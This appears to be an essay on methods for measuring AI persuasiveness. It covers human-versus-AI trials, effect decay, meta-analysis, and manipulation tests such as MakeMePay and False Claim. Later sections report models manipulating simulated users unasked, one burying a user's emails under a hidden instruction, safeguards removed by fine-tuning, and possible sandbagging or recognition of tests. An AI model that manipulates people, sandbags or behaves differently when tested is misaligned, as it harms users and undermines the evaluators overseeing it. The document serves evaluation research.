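The first three experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with five classes of people. Each conversation was about one of ten UK policy positions, and the outcome was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The software randomly assigned each participant on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the neutral AI. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The experiments produced 16,090 conversations, and those with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes.

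The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to rely on information. In the first two experiments, they moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral conversation did. Their lead depended on the human opponent:

| Human persuaders | Selection, preparation and pay | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited on Prolific, without a selection contest | 8.2 |
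| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, competing for a tiered prize pool | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who chose their issues, researched them in advance and had about 1.5 hours of practice conversations, with £1,000 bonuses on offer | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | Elite debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have written | 4.1 |
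| Professional canvassers | Staff of a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who got the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour plus a chance at the same prizes as the selected laypeople | 5.9 |

A trial that used only random laypeople would have found an AI lead more than a third larger than the lead over elite debaters. Either figure can be appropriate, depending on the concern. If the worry is that a cheap chatbot gives ordinary people persuasive power they lacked, laypeople are the natural comparison. For a government worried about political campaigns that already hire professionals, the debaters and canvassers are more relevant.

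Choosing an expert is hard because experience in a related job may not make someone better at the task being tested. The canvassers had far more experience than the tournament winners, but the AI beat both groups by similar margins. Canvassing presumably involves a lot of talking on doorsteps and in the street, whereas the tournament selected people for the experiment's own task, persuading strangers in text. A team that can't recruit champions could hold its own selection round. It should then measure the winners in new conversations, because some of them will have won by luck.

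A human baseline is also a sample of persuaders. If one debater had held all 1,030 of the elite debaters' conversations, the result would mostly reflect that debater's skill. The study used 56 debaters, and its statistical model allowed for differences between individuals. Persuaders' effects varied little within a class, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and no individual outperformed the AI.

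The result still covers only persuaders who were strangers to their targets. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and so might a friend or doctor the target already trusts. For a trial about fraud, the most relevant comparison would be a practised fraudster, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve hiring one.

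### Holding the AI to human speed

The AI had an advantage in these conversations. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The second experiment therefore included a constrained AI, with targets of 51 words per message and a 92-second delay to match the debaters.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models didn't reliably keep to the word limit, so the researchers gave each one a new target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the planned sample already collected, the next target is (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*). For example, if *E* is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51. The constrained AI averaged 55 words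 and 92 seconds. The procedure matches only the average length, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

Under these limits, the AI's effect fell by about 4.2 points, and it tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), so neither side could plausibly have been ahead by more than 1.7 points, which is less than half of the unconstrained AI's lead over the same debaters.

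The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. The researchers conclude that AI's lead comes from how much information it can supply. The experiment is good evidence that length and speed together matter, but it didn't vary the number of claims independently. The constraint also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point rating, and less empathetic partners can be less persuasive for reasons unrelated to facts.

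People disagree about whether a limit like this makes the contest fair. The case for it is that typing speed has little to do with skill in argument. With the same number of words and the same time, neither side clearly argued better in this experiment. The case against it is that speed is part of what the AI can do, and nobody using it to win votes would make it wait 92 seconds before answering. A company deciding whether to release a model should therefore rely on the unconstrained result and use the constrained one to understand where the lead comes from. The constrained result suggests, for example, that the lead would shrink on a channel that forces everyone to be brief.

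The human persuaders were restricted too. They couldn't copy and paste in the chat software, or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a professional with a file of prepared answers would normally be faster. Letting canvassers use such a file would also make the comparison more even, and would probably be more realistic than slowing down the AI.

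An AI and a canvasser can also be equally persuasive but differ in cost. At £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 of a canvasser's time, not counting any wait between conversations. An AI that was only as persuasive as the canvassers could therefore still appeal to a campaign with thousands of people to reach.

### Text and speech

The current title of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' paper limits its claim to text-based dialogue. This matters because the AI's lead seems to depend on how much it can write. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word message would take roughly two minutes to say, and many listeners would interrupt.

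*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a test in which 24 people could talk to an AI and hear its replies. Their beliefs moved significantly more than those of a control group, which apparently had only nine members. The test is some evidence that an AI can persuade by voice, but it included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether the AI would do better than a person on the phone.

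### When to measure the effect

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited their participants to a follow-up survey. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the policies again, between five and ten months after their conversations. The table gives their results in points relative to the control group, with 95% intervals for the follow-up:

| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
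|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

"AI moves attitudes by 13 points" and "AI moves attitudes by 2 points" are both accurate summaries of this experiment, so anyone reporting a persuasion effect has to state when the researchers measured it. The right time to measure depends on the harm. A political campaign may need people to stay convinced until polling day. The later column is the relevant one for claims about lasting changes in public opinion.

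The comparison between persuaders can also change over time. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, though the human figure is too imprecise to conclude that nothing remained. The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster than the humans', because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to examine each claim.

Effects probably don't fade at a steady rate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by about 60% a month, only around 1% would have remained after five months. The 14% in the later study suggests that most of the fading happens early, although the two studies used different models and participants. A single follow-up after a month would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how much of the effect will remain a month or a year later.

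The follow-up wasn't preregistered, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues left themselves less room to pick a favourable result by inviting everyone back and reusing their planned statistical models. The 1.5-point lead is still less secure than the original lead. A new trial should fix its follow-up date before it starts. The follow-up survey does ease the concern that people gave the answer they thought researchers wanted, since that is unlikely to produce an effect lasting several months.

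### How incentives and history change the lead

Liu and colleagues paid 354 ordinary Prolific users to compete with Claude. The 50 most persuasive each received a £10 bonus, so a typical persuader had about a one in seven chance of winning it. This is better than no incentive, but much weaker than a £1,000 bonus that a debater might prepare for. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

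In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, May 2025), quiz takers chose Claude's recommended answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' recommended answer 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). The paper's newer title, which is about when and why the models are more persuasive, fits the evidence better.

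One reason is that the result varied by model. In a second experiment, people followed DeepSeek v3 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but its interval runs from about −0.3 to 6.7 points, so a lead of several points remains possible. DeepSeek did have a significant lead when arguing for wrong answers. However, the team compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person, and some of the difference could come from who took part.

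Claude's lead also shrank as people gained experience with their persuader, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, or roughly one point per question. A one-question trial would have made Claude look far stronger. People seem to have learned from its mistakes. After they had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed it 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. There was no significant change after the same experience with a human persuader.

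A good record can make a persuader more effective. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 83% of trials and human persuaders in 65%. AIs with a history of helpful advice were more persuasive than those with a mixed record. The experiment didn't detect this benefit for humans, but it had only 123 trials in which to look for it. A team should decide whether its claim is about a stranger or an assistant that people have used for months, and give both persuaders the same history.

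Targets may work out whether the persuader is an AI even if the trial doesn't tell them. In the quiz, 91% of those who talked to Claude correctly guessed that it was an AI, while only about half of those who talked to a person correctly guessed that they had. Among those who talked to a person, people who thought their partner was an AI were about as easy to persuade as the others, which suggests that this belief made little difference. That comparison had little statistical power, though. A trial could settle the question by telling a random subset of participants whether their partner is an AI or a person.

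### What the average of several studies can show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, including the first quiz experiment. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and gave 12 estimates. Because they used different scales, the meta-analysis converted their results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled effect was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval of −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3.

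The leads of 4 to 8 points over human persuaders in 2026 may be compatible with this result, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven estimates concerned a single static message, where an AI can't use its speed in conversation. Two measured only how effective people thought a message was, and one, from the quiz, measured behaviour.

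The human comparison also varied. One study used vaccination messages from a public health authority, while *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* had the model debate human opponents in short debates. That study's headline figure is that GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The figure excludes pairs in which the AI and the human were equally persuasive, so it isn't the share of all debates that GPT-4 won.

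About three-quarters of the variation among the 12 estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The interval around 0.02 describes the average of these results, so a new trial could easily fall outside it. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic and the format (conversation or single message) explained the differences. Each factor alone explained little, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. In that combined analysis, results favoured the AI by about half a standard deviation more in conversations than in single messages.

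The explanation is shaky because it fits five adjustments to only 12 estimates. It also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models once the other factors are held constant, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their statistical model may be fitting noise. For a team planning a trial of a current chatbot, the study most similar to the planned trial is a better guide to the likely effect than the average of all seven.

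## Telling inability from refusal in automated tests

Simulated targets make it cheap to test an AI's skill at fraud, but a real person might respond differently. A low score is also ambiguous, because the AI may have refused to try.

### How MakeMePay and MakeMeSay work

In MakeMePay, the model under test tries to persuade a simulated target to hand over $100. The model is told that it is a successful con artist, and the target is told to be rational about using the money. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per comparison, always with GPT-4o as the target.

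The software also needs a rule for recognising a payment. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the target pays by writing a tag that contains an amount. If the target mentions a sum without using the tag, another model works out how much it gave. The conversation ends early if the target pays or withdraws.

OpenAI reports both the share of conversations that ended in a payment and the share of the available money that the persuader obtained. The two measures can rank models differently. In the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model, but often only a few dollars. Deep research, another OpenAI model, obtained the most money, 21% of what was available.

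The result also depends on the target's instructions. The version of *Make Me Pay* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, offers three kinds of target. The default is cautious but not overly suspicious. The "guarded" target knows that the other party will try to deceive it and is told not to give money away for any reason, while the "generous" one wants to give the money away as soon as possible. Almost any persuader should succeed with the generous target, so a MakeMePay score means little unless the report says which target was used. The test runs only 20 conversations by default, so even if none ended in a payment, the true payment rate could be as high as 14%.

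In MakeMeSay, the persuader receives a codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get the target to say it. The target learns about the game only afterwards, when it has to guess the codeword. The persuader wins if the target says the codeword before the persuader does and then fails to guess it. OpenAI runs 32 games per codeword and reports wins as a share of conversations. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games.

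Some of those wins might have happened anyway, since a target could say "exhausted" in any conversation. A team could estimate how many by running neutral conversations and counting how often each codeword comes up.

OpenAI noted that telling a model to play a game doesn't violate its policies, and that GPT-4.5 didn't refuse to play. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did refuse, so one company's models may refuse a task that another's accept.

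### Do simulated targets respond like people?

*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review led by Dementaviciute, covers 30 automated methods from 27 papers. Researchers have checked only some of these methods against people. The review reports strong agreement with people for methods that score the quality of an argument, but mixed agreement for methods that measure a change in belief or behaviour. MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are of the second kind, and OpenAI's two system cards don't compare the simulated target with human targets.

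*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about using models in place of people. It reports that when models tried to persuade each other, the results agreed with human evaluations and earlier human studies. But it also reports that GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B, so the two models can't both be good substitutes for the same person. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers dispute whether language models represent human thinking well enough for such tests.

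A simulated target's resistance can also depend on its instructions. In one test that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the persuader makes a harmless request and the target is instructed to resist. Without that instruction, the target agreed to almost everything. The success rate therefore depends as much on the researchers' wording as on the persuader.

Rankings of persuaders seem more reliable. When a Claude model replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated target in two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. That makes simulated targets more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often people would give in. But in a test about eating less meat, the rankings from a target playing someone easy to persuade and one playing someone hard to persuade correlated at −0.30.

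Two simulated targets can also agree and both be wrong about how people would respond. A team can check for this on a harmless task by having several persuaders talk to both people and the simulated target, then comparing how the persuaders rank with each. Matching rankings give some support for using the simulated target on similar tasks, but much less for using it to study fraud.

### Nine tests and seven winners

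Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models in 2026. GPT-4.1-mini played the target and GPT-4o acted as judge wherever a test needed one. Because the tests use different units, the team compared how they ranked the models. The last column shows how closely each ranking followed general capability, measured by a knowledge and reasoning test and an instruction-following test:

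| Test | The model's task | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Rational persuasion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational persuasion | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rational persuasion | 0.58 |
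| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a codeword | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Get money as a con artist | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Support a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Manipulation | Not analysed |

Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests with stable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25. With Mislead Debate included, it was 0.235.

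Random variation could produce disagreement like this if each test had used too few questions or conversations. To check, the team repeatedly split each test's items into two random halves and compared the scores. The estimated reliability of the eight tests was between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 would mean no noise, so each test was fairly consistent with itself.

Dementaviciute and colleagues also estimated how well the tests would agree without noise. The standard formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if two tests have reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.97 and their rankings correlate at 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.25/√(0.82 × 0.97), or 0.28. The researchers used the lowest plausible reliabilities, which give the largest correction, and the average correlation still rose only to 0.29. A common benchmark for two measures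 of the same thing is 0.7.

This rules out an unlucky choice of questions as the main cause, but the choice of models still matters. The interval for the average correlation across possible sets of models runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so another fifteen models might show a moderate correlation. The average was 0.35 among the ten models the team ran on its own hardware, but 0.00 among the other five, which included the strongest. Regulators care most about models like those five, though five are too few for a general conclusion.

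Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The main analysis scored refused attempts and empty replies as zero. Leaving these attempts out raised average agreement from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from a single result, Claude Fable 5.1's refusal to play MakeMeSay. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every conversation.

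The type of task may explain more. Agreement among the five tests of rational persuasion was 0.56. There was almost no agreement among the three stable tests of manipulation (0.03) or between them and the rational tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. The grouping by type of task wasn't statistically significant after correction, and neither were the team's other groupings.

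### A low score from a persuasive model

False Claim shows why a refusal can be hard to spot. The persuader receives a question and a false answer and must write a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. The simulated target reads the paragraph and answers the question. With 120 questions and eleven persuasion strategies, each model writes 1,320 paragraphs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Software that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss these corrections. When the model argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

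If every paragraph that corrected the claim scores zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score is 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. A model that declined 12% of the time, the lowest share in the study, and otherwise succeeded at the median rate would score 0.88 × 0.63, or about 0.55. It would rank higher than Sol despite being less persuasive when it tried.

| Question about GPT-5.6 Sol | Paragraphs counted | Answer |
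|---|---|---|
| How often does the released model mislead the target when asked once? | About 432 successes in 1,320 | 33% |
| How often does it succeed when it argues as asked? | About 432 successes in 475 | 91% |
| How often does it correct the claim instead? | About 845 in 1,320 | 64% |

The 33% figure applies to someone who asks the released model once and accepts whatever it writes. A determined user could ask again. If each request had an independent 36% chance of producing the misleading paragraph, three requests would produce at least one 74% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the model may decline some questions however often the user asks.

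The 91% is a better measure of ability, but it may be too high. GPT-5.6 Sol could have argued mainly for the false claims that were easiest to defend. If it had argued for all of them, its success rate could have been anywhere from 33%, if it had failed on every claim it declined to argue, to 97%, if it had succeeded on every one. Researchers could narrow that range by comparing models on the questions that all of them argued as asked. GPT-4.1-mini both labelled the paragraphs and played the target. If it tended to label unconvincing paragraphs as corrections, that would also make the 91% too high.

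A model's rank depended largely on the share of paragraphs it declined. Across the fifteen models, that share correlated with the score at −0.81, and the more capable models declined more often. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that argued as asked, the test's average agreement with the other stable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Excluding only direct refusals had understated how much willingness affects the results.

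### Ability, willingness and tendency

Ability is how well a model persuades when it tries. Willingness is whether it tries when someone asks. Tendency is whether it manipulates people without being asked. A fraudster needs a model that is able and willing, while a model with a strong tendency to manipulate could harm an ordinary user.

To test models' willingness to persuade, Kowal and colleagues told them to convince a simulated user of 600 statements, from harmless facts to calls for violence. A second model then judged whether each message tried to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeded. The team counted refusals separately from replies that neither refused nor tried to persuade. Qwen3-32B often gave the latter on the most harmful topics, and counting only refusals would have missed them.

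On 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 cases. When asked directly to help with the same acts, it refused all 100 times. Its safety training had apparently covered helping with harmful acts better than persuading people to commit them. GPT-4o is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

Such counts also depend on the model that judges the attempts. Five judges found attempts in 56% to 65% of the same GPT-4o conversations. In a sample of messages that excluded outright refusals, the usual judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time. The simulated user can also affect whether a model attempts persuasion, as well as whether it succeeds. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 28% to 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user.

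Measuring a model's tendency to manipulate requires a task in which manipulation would help but the model isn't told to manipulate. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six such settings, with 13,590 scenarios in total. In one setting, the model sells a product and a scripted buyer asks five factual questions. The score is the share of answers that are false or misleading. The researchers varied the instructions in five steps, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and included a baseline with no instruction either way. They also varied the rewards and how much the model stood to gain from manipulating.

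In the sales setting, product quality affected the results most. A seller with a good product has little reason to lie, so a test that used only good products would find little manipulation. In a bargaining game, the biggest factor was a penalty for overstating what the goods were worth to the model. When the penalty was large enough that lying clearly lost out, five of the models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. A single number for a model's tendency would hide these differences.

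Asking openly for manipulation can even produce less of it. In another setting, a model sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction that gave it a reason to bury certain messages. GPT-5.5 buried about 6 percentage points more of them when its prompt encouraged selfishness than when it explicitly permitted manipulation. The difference is small, but it suggests that a high refusal rate on explicit requests doesn't guarantee good behaviour without them.

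A model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. With manipulation permitted, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055 across the first five settings. With six models, though, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, which weakens this evidence. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in what the scores measured rather than from the models. In a debate, the score was how far the jurors' beliefs moved, which depends partly on ability. In a game about a shared pool of tokens, it was how much the model kept for itself, which needn't involve deceiving anyone.

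### Measuring ability itself

A developer can test a model before its final safety training, when it is less likely to refuse. OpenAI did this with the o1 family. For o1-mini and o1-preview, safety measures significantly reduced what the models obtained in MakeMePay. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports that payments fell from about 25% of conversations to 11%. For o1 itself, the payment rate rose from about 24% to 27%, while the money obtained fell from about 5% to 4% of the total. With 1,000 conversations for each version, chance could easily explain the 3-point rise.

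In the same system card, OpenAI left the final version of o1 out of a comparison of short political messages because it refused. The earlier version won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which is useful evidence of ability. But readers who want to know about the released model also need its refusal rate, which they can't learn from its absence on a chart.

Outside researchers usually have only the released model. They can change its instructions or, if the developer allows it, train it further. Kowal and colleagues used extra training to remove GPT-4o's safeguards, and its refusal rates on five kinds of harmful topic fell from 9–39% to 0–2%. This shows how fragile its refusals were, but the team didn't measure whether the messages worked. Extra training can change a model's skill as well as its willingness.

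Better prompts and tools may raise a score without any training. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI reported trying several set-ups but still called its results lower bounds, because other prompts, longer conversations or more training could bring out more ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cautioned in the same card that outside tests of a finished model support only limited assurances about safety. The EU Code expects evaluators to have the version with the fewest safeguards, which should make measurements of ability more common.

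Since 2024, evaluators of AI agents have also had a method for sorting failures. A spurious failure has a simple fix and says little about ability, such as a crash or a refusal that a little training would remove. A real failure remains after a serious attempt to fix it. For a persuasion test, the sorting might look like this:

| What happened | In a test of ability | In a test of the released model |
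|---|---|---|
| The model refused or corrected the claim | Spurious: test a version without the safeguards | Count it as no success and report it separately |
| A length limit cut off the message | Spurious: raise the limit and rerun | Rerun, unless users face the same limit |
| The judge's reply was unreadable | Spurious: judge the conversation again | Judge the conversation again |
| The model argued well but the target refused | Real: count it | Count it |
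| The target noticed the codeword | Real: count it | Count it |

Length limits can greatly affect results. In Mislead Debate, Dementaviciute and colleagues capped each message at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Answers they generated without the cap were more reliable and produced a quite different ranking of the models, which had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original.

In some tests of AI agents, evaluators may count a run as a success if it would have succeeded without a spurious failure. That would be a mistake in a persuasion test, because nobody knows whether the target would have given in. The team should rerun the conversation instead.

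Deciding why a run failed takes some judgement, so a team should develop its fixes on practice tasks and keep a separate set for the final test. It should also save every transcript so an outsider can check the reason for each failure. If reruns lower the score in a test of ability, the outsider should be suspicious, since fixing faults ought to raise it. A team can also practise on a model trained to hide an ability unless it sees a password. If the team's methods can't uncover that ability, they might also miss a hidden ability in the model under test.

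### Could the model recognise the test?

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Either would lower its manipulation score. Many tests are easy to recognise because their prompts are unlike what real users write. For example, a prompt might tell the model that it is a successful con artist and that its next contact has just received $100.

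Recognising the test could also raise a model's score. A model that would refuse to defraud a person may not treat taking imaginary money from another model as harmful. The overall effect of recognition on the score is therefore unclear. Zaman and colleagues say they didn't measure whether their models recognised the test, and call the effect of recognition on behaviour an open question. They add that this limitation applies to all research on manipulation by language models.

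A team could investigate this by writing two versions of each scenario, one obviously artificial and one that looks like ordinary use, and assigning them at random. It would need about 375 attempts per version to detect a fall in the share of declined requests from 64% to 54%, which is cheap with simulated targets. The two versions should otherwise be as similar as possible, because a more realistic request may also seem more harmful. Identical results would be only weak reassurance, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

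Testing a version without safety training helps separate refusal from inability, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging. Extra training that rewards success might reveal a hidden ability. If the score jumps after very little of it, the model probably had most of the skill already.

### Reporting the result

Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend choosing several tasks that match the risk and stating what the model was asked to do in each. They want researchers to report refusals, including indirect ones, separately from persuasive success, and to report how closely the scores follow general capability. Where possible, researchers should use more than one judge or simulated target and check the results against human judgements.

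Separating refusals from success is the most urgent of these changes, because it takes little work and can reverse the meaning of a low score. Of the seven academic studies that supplied tests for the comparison, five didn't mention refusals at all. But indirect refusals have to be defined separately for each task. The team measured them only for False Claim, where a paragraph either supports the false answer or doesn't. In MakeMePay, a model playing the con artist could ask for money half-heartedly because it is reluctant or because it is bad at the task, and the transcript may not show which.

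The advice on capability is harder for a company to follow, because a correlation requires scores from many models and a company may have only a few to test. It could run the same tests on other companies' public models, but it would then be comparing its own model before safety training with models that have already had it.

Different tasks will often produce conflicting results, and the recommendations don't say how to combine them. Averaging them seems unwise for a release decision, because a model that is very good at obtaining money but poor at changing opinions could get a reassuring average and still be useful to fraudsters. It would be better to set a limit for each task that represents a serious risk, and to investigate if the model exceeds any limit.

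Human checks are hardest to get for the tests that most need them, such as tests of fraud. The team could compare its judge's verdicts with human ones on only one of the three judged tests, Rationale, which asks for an honest justification of an argument. The two agreed 77% of the time. For fraud, researchers may have to rely on human studies with small stakes and on records of real scams.

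## Counting every attempt and reporting failures

A team can separate refusals, crashes and real failures only if it has recorded all of them. Many persuasion attempts leave no public record, and failures are less likely to leave one than successes because successes make better stories.

Suppose an AI persuades 10% of the people it talks to, and testers publish 90% of their successes but only 20% of their failures. From every 100 attempts, they publish 9 successes and 18 failures, so readers see a success rate of 33%. If *p* is the true rate, and testers publish a share *a* of successes and a share *b* of failures, the published rate is *ap*/(*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)). Even after 10,000 attempts, the published rate would still be about 33%, and its narrow confidence interval would make it look reliable.

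Selective counting can also make an AI look safe. A company that hopes to release a model has a reason to blame each of the model's successes on a fault in the test and to accept each failure without checking for one.

The same thing can happen without anyone meaning to mislead. If a team reruns every failed attempt once, assuming that something went wrong, and counts only the rerun, a true rate of 10% turns into 19%. Trying several versions of a persuader can also inflate the rate. Suppose a team writes ten sets of instructions, each of which would persuade 10% of people, and tests each set on 20 people. There is a 36% chance that at least one set will persuade five or more of its 20 people, an apparent rate of 25% or higher. The team should report all ten results and test the best set again on new people.

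### Keeping a register

By 2008, Yudkowsky had stopped playing the AI-box game himself, and he put out a call for new players that is now on the forum LessWrong. He asked them to announce every game and its bet in advance, so that readers would have some idea of the statistics even if some games never took place. He also wanted gatekeepers to say whether they thought a human-level mind could persuade them, and whether a transhuman AI could. He wanted both players, preferably, to be verifiably real people.

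Announcing games in advance lets readers count the missing results. Suppose players announce 12 games and later report five results, three of them wins for the AI. The AI then won between 3 and 10 of the 12 games, or 25% to 83%, depending on the seven missing results. Without the announcements, readers would see only three wins in five games and might take 60% as the success rate.

The request was only a courtesy, and a player could still practise in private and announce a game once they felt ready. Some planned games also never took place. One would-be gatekeeper wrote that every AI player who had agreed to a game had backed out.

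A research team controls its own software, so it can keep a stricter register of attempts. The software should number each attempt before the persuader sends anything, and each attempt should have one recorded outcome, such as success, failure, withdrawal, technical fault or a stop for safety. A restarted attempt gets a new number, and the old one stays in the register. Someone who doesn't know how the attempt turned out should decide whether a fault was serious enough to justify the restart. The team can then publish the totals even if it has to keep the conversations private.

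NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends logging what security testers do, and researchers can use the same log to count the total number of attempts when calculating a success rate.

### The AI-box record

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list on 6 July 2002 that there had been two games so far, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. He had won both. His rules page still lists only those two games. In 2008 he wrote that he had never got around to adding the three later games, which were played for higher stakes. He disclosed his two losses himself, so the omission looks more like neglect than concealment, but anyone relying on the rules page would still think that he had never lost.

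The other AI player with a published total is Tuxedage, who lost his first reported game in January 2013. Later that year, he announced that he had "won—twice", but he had played one of those games as the gatekeeper. He then lost two games and won two more, and at the end of the year he gave his record as three wins and three losses. That record matches his posts only if it excludes the game he won as gatekeeper.

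| AI player | Date | Games | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, for $10 and $20 | March and July 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, for higher stakes | By 2008 | 3 | 1 |
| Tuxedage | January 2013 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuxedage | By early September 2013 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuxedage | September 2013 | 2 | 0 |
| Tuxedage | By the end of December 2013 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 11 | 6 |

Yudkowsky won three of five games, a rate of 60% with an exact 95% interval of about 15% to 95%. There is a 2.5% chance that a player whose true win rate is at the lower limit would win three or more games out of five, and the same chance that a player at the upper limit would win three or fewer. The two players together won six of 11 games, which gives an interval of 23% to 83%.

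The record also can't show whether the stakes mattered. The 30% probability given earlier, that both of Yudkowsky's losses would fall in the high-stakes games by chance, is the *p*-value of a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Even if he had lost all three high-stakes games, *p* would have been 0.10, so no result from two low-stakes and three high-stakes games could have reached the usual 5% threshold. Three wins at low stakes and three losses at high stakes would only just have reached it.

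The games weren't random draws from some larger set, although these intervals are calculated as if they were. Yudkowsky stopped after two losses in a row. Tuxedage refused to play friends and, after his win, raised his price to $300 a game plus $450 if he won. Both players' opponents had volunteered.

Uncounted games are a bigger problem. In 2013, five years after Yudkowsky's call, even a keen player like Tuxedage couldn't say how many games there had been. He believed that he and Yudkowsky were the only AI players who had ever won, out of "many many" games, but he asked readers to prove him wrong and later added a link to one other win. A commenter also half-remembered a series by another player in which every gatekeeper but one had released the AI, but admitted that this memory was extremely fallible.

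Unreported games could greatly lower the win rate. The table shows six wins in 11 games, or 55%. If other AI players had lost 40 unreported games, the rate would be six in 51, or 12%. A third person read the log of Tuxedage's 2013 win over a gatekeeper called SoundLogic and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. That makes the win more credible, but it doesn't show how many other people played and lost.

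### No successes, and no difference

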